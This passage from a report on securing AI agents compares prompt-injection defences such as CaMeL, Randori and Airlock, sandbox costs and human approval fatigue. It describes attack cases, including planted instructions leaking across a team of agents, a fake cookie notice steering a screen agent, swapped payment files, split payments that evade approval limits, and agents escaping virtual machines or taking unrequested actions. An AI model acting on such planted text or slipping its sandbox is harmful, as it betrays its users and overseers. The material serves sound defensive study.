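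The policies can cost much more. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, with and without policies, and compared it with their own system, ELBA:

| Model | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
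| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 8 |

Across the four models, CaMeL completed 61 of 84 attempts (73%) without policies and 20 (24%) with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a similar pattern in banking, where CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts with policies on, about half as many as with them off.

Without policies, though, some attacks in the banking tests succeeded. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so the attacker could choose the action. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

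*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, on the whole benchmark, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, though a small share of attacks succeeded against it. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, which may have affected CaMeL's score. All three comparisons that found such large losses also come from people proposing an alternative. Still, the comparisons used different code and settings, and all found that CaMeL at its most secure left most ordinary tasks unfinished.

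### Recovering some of the lost tasks

Part of the loss comes from plans that break a policy when another plan for the same task would comply. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant action, so it may do a lot of work before it has to stop. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs.

Their software maps all the routes the program could take, then looks for one that breaks a rule. In the email example, the map shows that the recipient's address will come from the reader, so the plan would break a rule that requires a trusted recipient. The software reports that route to the planner, which can try again, perhaps by taking Bob's address from the user's contacts.

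The check also covers rules about a whole task. A company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the planner can add one. To keep the map finite, the software treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Other tasks fail because they need untrusted data to determine an important detail, such as the amount of a payment. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planner declare in its program that an action may use a particular piece of untrusted data. They call this endorsement. The planner must write the endorsement before anyone reads the data, so an attacker can't ask for it.

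Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and about as many as CaMeL with policies off. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, but that total overstates its resistance, because about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the plan would never contain. Both successful attacks were among the other 423, where the success rate was still under 0.5%.

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak through CaMeL. Suppose that a program sets a public value to "yes", and changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is below a certain amount. Otherwise, the value stays "yes" and CaMeL still treats it as public, although anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. CaMeL also tries again after a policy blocks an attempt. Whether the attempt was blocked can reveal one bit, and a hostile program can repeat the process, much like the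 program that filled the disk quota in Millen's story. Garby and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that their own interpreter tracks such flows correctly. Like most guarantees of this kind, the proofs do not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

Another approach lets one model alternate between reading and acting, as an ordinary agent does, so that it can adjust its plan to what it has read, but restricts the code it writes. ELBA and TACIT both work this way. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT. In both systems, software checks each piece of code before running it and rejects any that could send data somewhere forbidden. ELBA completed 37 of 84 Slack attempts with policies on, compared with 20 for CaMeL. TACIT was about as useful as CaMeL on the full benchmark and failed against one attack. It booked the correct hotel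 but quoted a planted review that recommended a different one, which counts as a success for the attacker in AgentDojo.

### When agents work in teams

A company may give an agent assistants, such as one that reads a database and another that sends messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each of them with CaMeL doesn't protect the team as a whole. They asked a lead agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

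The database agent returned the planted text as untrusted data, and the lead agent handled it correctly. But the lead agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step to send the email.

The remedy is to split every request into instructions, which go to the next agent's planner, and outside data, which travels separately so the planner can't see it. This version, multi-CaMeL, stopped all the attacks in the test. Its completion rate on the professional tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's on average, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models.

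### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that works through an ordinary screen, because its planner has to plan mouse clicks without seeing it. The planner has no advance information about whether a website will show a cookie notice or whether the browser is already open.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planner writes a program in advance with branches for many possible situations. At each step, the program queries the reader about what is on the screen, compares the answer with the planner's predictions, and follows one of the branches. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

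An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Policies are little help here, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

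### Restricted modes for people at high risk

A developer can also offer a stricter version of an agent alongside the ordinary one for people whom attackers are especially likely to target, such as a journalist with confidential sources or the head of a company. Such a mode, like OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, switches off risky features instead of trying to make each one safe.

The developer can let the agent read stored copies of web pages but not live ones. A hijacked agent can still put a password in the address it requests, but the request goes only to the developer's stored copies, so the attacker doesn't receive it. The user still gets most reference material but may miss this morning's news. The developer could likewise let the agent draft messages but not send them.

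These restrictions block ways for data to leave, but hostile text can still reach the model. An attacker might no longer be able to steal a journalist's notes but could still make the assistant summarize them wrongly. The user still has to check important answers.

If the mode is optional, someone who uses an assistant to plan meals can keep live browsing, while a journalist with sensitive files accepts older pages. But users have to know they are at risk to choose it, and someone who turns it off for one urgent task may forget to turn it back on. An employer could set the mode centrally for staff who handle the most sensitive files, and give them a second account without private data for live browsing.

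### What isolation costs in speed

A sandbox can slow an agent down even when it doesn't block anything. The size of the slowdown depends partly on what separates the agent's programs from the rest of the computer.

A container gives a program its own view of files and networks, but it shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine, so the separation is usually stronger. Sandlock is lighter than either. It runs an ordinary program and sets which files, connections and operations the existing kernel will refuse.

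Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

| System | Type | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Restricted ordinary program | 6 ms |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | Sandbox with a substitute kernel | 200 ms |
| Docker | Container | 300 ms |

Sandlock itself accounts for about 5 of its 6 milliseconds. In a test with a common database program, it caused no measurable slowdown once the program was running.

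Start-up time matters because a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If it runs 30 and starts a new Docker container for each, it spends nine seconds of every minute waiting. The wait is three seconds with Firecracker and under a fifth of a second with Sandlock. A developer can avoid most of the delay by keeping one container open for the whole task, but then a hostile command can leave something behind that affects later commands.

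Sandlock's speed comes with weaker protection against a skilled attacker. Wang and Zheng assume that the computer's kernel has no exploitable flaws, and a program that found one could escape. OpenAI's agents also found ways out of virtual machines in 2026.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger design for containing agents that might break out of a sandbox. It uses two virtual machines, which special hardware isolates from each other and from the host computer. The agent works in one, and the other checks all the agent's requests for files and network connections, keeps its passwords and records what it does. An agent that takes complete control of its own virtual machine still can't change the rules or erase the record.

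Airlock slowed file operations and small network messages by less than 15%. If an agent spends a tenth of its time on files, a 15% slowdown there adds only 1.5% to the whole task. Network bandwidth fell by 51 to 70%, but the practical effect is usually smaller than those figures suggest. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection between the two virtual machines would still carry 3 gigabits per second after a 70% loss, which is faster than a one-gigabit internet line. The loss would slow an agent that moves large datasets between machines in the same building. Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock on a small development board that only approximates the intended hardware, so results on a server may differ.

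### Tasks that faster computers can't restore

More or faster machines can make up for a slowdown, but they don't help with a task that the rules forbid. Even with all its hardware, Airlock will send a stolen file to an attacker if the owner's policy permits the connection.

According to Foerster and colleagues, planning before reading conflicts directly with tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the steps. If a user tells the email assistant to do whatever Anna's message asks, a planner that can't see the message can't plan the steps. The program could carry out any instruction it finds in the message, but then anyone who can alter the message or write in Anna's name controls the assistant. It is safer for the user to read the message first and tell the assistant which steps to take, but this leaves the user with part of the work.

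In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction and so made the attacker's payment. Without endorsement, it would have refused to pay both the attacker's request and the genuine bill.

Garby and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm such actions. This brings back the problem of people who approve everything, so the assistant should ask rarely. It could pay familiar recipients automatically up to a fixed amount, and show the user the name, account and amount for any other payment. If 28 of a household's 30 monthly bills met those conditions, the user would have two to check.

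## Judging whether the result is secure and still useful

The owner of a system usually has to choose among several ways to isolate it. Benign utility and attack success rate, the two measures that researchers use with AgentDojo, allow a comparison if both describe the same configuration. If a developer counts the tasks an agent completes with its policies off and the attacks it stops with them on, the results don't show whether the agent is both useful and secure in either configuration.

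### Comparing configurations

Suppose that a company tries four configurations of an agent on the same tasks and the same attacks, with these invented results:

| Configuration | Tasks completed per 1,000 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 800 | 20% |
| Allow-list | 760 | 5% |
| Human approval of every action | 740 | 8% |
| Strict isolation | 700 | 1% |

The company can rule out requiring human approval for every action, because the allow-list lets more tasks finish and stops more attacks. None of the three remaining options beats another on both measures, so the choice depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

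Take the open configuration and strict isolation first. Each completed task is worth $10, and five attacks arrive with every 1,000 tasks. Strict isolation loses 100 tasks, or $1,000. It cuts successful attacks from 1 (5 × 20%) to 0.05 (5 × 1%), so it prevents 0.95 of them. It pays for itself if

0.95 × cost of a successful attack > $1,000,

which means that an attack has to cost more than about $1,050. An agent that books meeting rooms probably falls below that figure, and one that pays invoices probably exceeds it.

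The allow-list may still be a better choice than strict isolation when an attack costs more than $1,050, the point at which strict isolation beats the open configuration. The allow-list loses only $400 and prevents 0.75 attacks, so it beats the open configuration once an attack costs more than about $530. Moving from the allow-list to strict isolation loses another $600 and prevents only 0.2 more attacks, so it is worthwhile only when an attack costs more than $3,000. A company that left the allow-list out of the comparison would adopt strict isolation at too low an attack cost.

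Small errors in the attack success rate can change these thresholds a lot. If none of 100 test attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%. If strict isolation let through 3% of attacks, it would be better than the allow-list only above $6,000. Testers need about 300 attacks without a success to be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than 1%.

The company will probably have to run these tests itself. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control designs on a shared benchmark.

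The two measures also miss some problems. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. An agent that fixes a bug and also rewrites a neighbouring file has completed its task without being attacked, but its owner may be unhappy with the extra change. A completed task can also hide a real attack. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of web agents, 194 attacks made a guarded agent change something, and the agent still finished the user's task in 182 of those cases. Testers therefore need to check everything the agent changed as well as the result the user asked for.

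### When attackers study the defence

Many tests, such as AgentDojo, use a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. In one method, a language model wrote attacks, a program ran them against the defended system and scored them, and the model used the scores to write better attacks. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

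The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Another defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The attack success rate against it rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to finish before it could do the user's, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

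The human participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same set.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave themselves plenty of computing power, and against some filters they could see the filter's confidence in each verdict. An ordinary criminal may have neither advantage. All 12 defences depend on a model or filter that resists or recognizes hostile text, and none works mainly by restricting what an agent can do. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on such defences alone, but little evidence about sandboxes and one-way gateways.

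Fixed tests can rank defences in the wrong order. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) measured how often malicious pop-ups compromised web agents. On one agent, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time against the defence SnapGuard and 70.4% against another, DeAction, which made SnapGuard look far better. But adapted attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time against SnapGuard and 74.1% against DeAction, so DeAction held up slightly better.

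In the invented example, suppose attackers study strict isolation and raise their success rate against it from 1% to 15%. It then prevents 0.25 attacks per 1,000 tasks and is worth its cost only if an attack costs more than $4,000. But attackers who try harder would probably do better against the open configuration too. If their success rate there rises from 20% to 60%, strict isolation prevents 2.25 attacks per 1,000 tasks and is worth its cost if an attack costs more than about $440. Testers who adapt their attacks only to the defended version can therefore wrongly conclude that a useful defence isn't worth its cost.

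*BrowseSafe++* avoids this mistake by running the same search for attacks with and without its detector, which checks each web page before the agent reads it. The detector blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages, but attackers with up to 64 attempts per task still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without it. At the example's rate of five attackers per 1,000 tasks, a defence with that effect would prevent about 0.47 successful attacks. If it cost $1,000 in lost tasks, it would be worth using only if each successful attack cost more than about $2,100.

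Some evidence suggests that controls outside the model hold up better against adapted attacks than defences inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such control, Progent. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and attacks adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the adapted attacks all followed a single handwritten template, and the paper calls the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive rather than conclusive.

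Barriers outside the model can also have ordinary software flaws, and testing for those takes skilled hackers. Rashidi describes the coding agent category at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest. Contestants had to break through a security boundary during normal use of the agent, and persuading the model to say something didn't count. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, the three products on offer.

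### How a good design decays

A configuration that passes a demanding test may be much weaker months later because its users have changed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Exceptions therefore accumulate, as they do on any allow-list.

Suppose a team adds two exceptions a month to its allow-list, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving an attacker a usable route. After two years the list has 48 exceptions, and the chance that at least one route is open is about 38%. If each exception expires after three months, only six are in force at any moment and the chance is about 6%. This rule causes staff little inconvenience if they can renew an exception they still need in a minute.

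Complicated rules make the drift harder to see. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. OpenClaw has separate allow-lists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complex rules about which takes priority. Users may weaken the protection without realizing it. An audit can miss the error because the policy is valid, even though it isn't what the user meant.

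Human approval also becomes less reliable as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A more telling test is to include dangerous commands and count how many of them people block. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

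Tiredness explains only part of the failure, because even fresh reviewers let through about five of every six dangerous commands. Many prompts don't give people enough to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of misuse by agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails overall.

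Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual prompts. People apparently do read the plans, but they may reject them because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

Even a careful reviewer will miss an attack they can't see. Eykholt and colleagues tested a company's coding assistant that acted on bug reports once a developer had tagged them. An attacker could hide instructions in a report that the developer couldn't see on screen but the assistant would still read. The assistant's makers had treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant did next.

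### Why people work around controls

In 1999, Adams and Sasse published a study of why office workers handled passwords so badly. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from a technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. One employee said he did so because he had to change his password every month, and another said that constant changes led people to choose passwords that were easy to guess. Most users cared about security when they could see a reason for it, but they got around rules that didn't fit their work, such as individual passwords for a job a whole team shared.

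For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefit to themselves and to the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a point, after which compliance declines, so a company should manage employees' willingness to comply like any other limited budget.

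A new control can weaken an old one. Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day, and logins take six minutes and scanning files takes three. A new four-minute approval form brings the total to thirteen. The employee will skip something, and it may well be the scan, even if the scan matters far more than the form.

Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is or how much it varies. But *Comply or die is dead*, which analysed interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke security policies largely because they thought the policies conflicted with productive work.

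Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic. He put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, which is 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes. If everyone spent one minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, or about 265 times the losses. Herley concluded that people who ignore such advice are behaving rationally. In his view, advice does more good than harm only if

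ΔCost < Δp × H,

where ΔCost is the added effort, Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim. The strict isolation example uses the same test, with $1,000 as the cost and 0.95 in place of Δp.

The users Herley describes made the effort themselves and lost little when an attack succeeded, because banks refunded most of the money. At work, the employee still makes the effort, but the employer or its customers suffer the loss. An employee can therefore rationally skip a control that is well worth having for the company. Explaining the danger may help, but the company can deal with the cause by reducing the effort or allowing paid time for it.

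An employer that blocks AI services gives its staff a reason to try to get around the block. An employee can photograph a document and ask a chatbot about it on a personal phone, and the company's logs won't record it.

Suppose, using the invented figures, that staff take 40 of the 100 tasks they lost under strict isolation to an unapproved tool that is as easy to attack as the open configuration. Those 40 tasks lead to 0.04 successful attacks on average, almost as many as the 0.048 from the other 960. But they also recover $400 of work, so the company is worse off only if an attack costs more than about $10,500. If an attack costs less, strict isolation is too strict for those 40 tasks, and the company would do better to approve a tool for them and keep the logs.

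### Does security have to cost usefulness?

Some usable-security researchers reject the idea that security and usability must trade off. *The security-usability tradeoff myth* (Sasse and Smith, 2016) introduced a special issue of a security magazine on the subject. In *Debunking Security-Usability Tradeoff Myths* (2016), Sasse and Smith discussed the myth's origins with Herley and two other researchers.

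The password study supports them. Requiring people to change their passwords every month is meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but it took effort and led some people to choose weaker passwords or write them down. Like human approval of every action in the first example, such a rule can be dropped without losing security or usefulness because another option does better on both measures. This is true even if people have long considered the inconvenience necessary for security.

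Better design has also helped with permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that offers limited permissions, such as access to one folder, whereas an ordinary "Always Allow" button gives unrestricted use of a tool. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. With the new system, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often. The study was small, but the design reduces what a careless click exposes, so it doesn't depend on people becoming more careful.

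*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that agents completed all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. Simulated users gave the approvals, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond. The tests also showed that an attacker could get around rules that require approval only for large payments by splitting a payment into small ones. A limit on the total stopped this. An assistant that automatically pays household bills up to a fixed amount also needs a limit on the total.

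Anthropic says its auto mode, in which software reviews actions in place of the user, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Business customers who adopted it also submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and early adopters may have been busier to begin with. Even so, if the figures for dangerous commands are roughly right, replacing most approval prompts made Claude Code both safer and more useful.

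Other researchers think some loss will remain however good the design is. Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith (2023), in *Eight Lightweight Usable Security*, write for developers who have to weigh usability against security. Smith also helped edit the special issue on the "myth", so the two camps are closer than the issue's title suggests. Eykholt and colleagues make a stronger claim about OpenClaw, calling its exposure to planted instructions "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user". On some computers, the permission that lets OpenClaw install updates would also let an attacker who controls it change the passwords.

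That argument is convincing when the system can't distinguish the useful action from the harmful one, as when a user tells an assistant to do whatever Anna's message asks. Better wording on a prompt won't help the assistant determine whether the message is genuine.

Avoidable losses may persist too, because somebody has to pay to remove them. In *When User Needs Meet Power*, Parkin (2025) argues that organizations often ignore usability improvements or adopt only the parts that suit them. Some companies that heard the case against expiring passwords only lengthened the time between changes. Parkin suggests showing decision-makers how an improvement gets them something they already want. For example, companies adopted self-service password resets partly because the resets reduced the need for helpdesk staff.

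A company can sort its failed tasks by cause to find out how much of the loss is avoidable. Suppose 70 of the 100 tasks lost to strict isolation failed because of missing packages, confusing prompts or outdated rules, and the other 30 failed because they needed something an attacker could also use. If better design recovers the 70 without letting in more attacks, the cost of isolation falls from $1,000 to $300, and isolation pays for itself once an attack costs more than about $320. The remaining 30 tasks are a trade-off between security and usefulness, and the company can decide whether to give them up or have a person do them.

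### What a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can learn a lot from how people use the system:

- The test report should give benign utility and attack success for the version now in use. A new model, tool or exception can change both. The testers should have adapted their attacks to that version and to an undefended one, and should say how many attempts they made.
- Every exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. If nobody can name one that the team has removed, the list is probably only growing.
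- Lists of forbidden commands deserve suspicion. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from public code, which found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them easy to get around, depending on the method. Allow-lists need checking too, because Eykholt and colleagues found that some harmless-looking commands on one could start other programs.
- If people approve nearly everything, the reviewer can add a few simulated requests that they ought to refuse and count how many they catch.
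- Security monitoring should cover the agent itself. In one of the systems that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the alarms ignored the agent's malicious actions because they came from a trusted internal service.
- A fall in complaints or requests for exceptions may mean that the rules now fit the work, or that staff have found another way to do it. The reviewer can ask several of them to show how they handled the last task that the system blocked.
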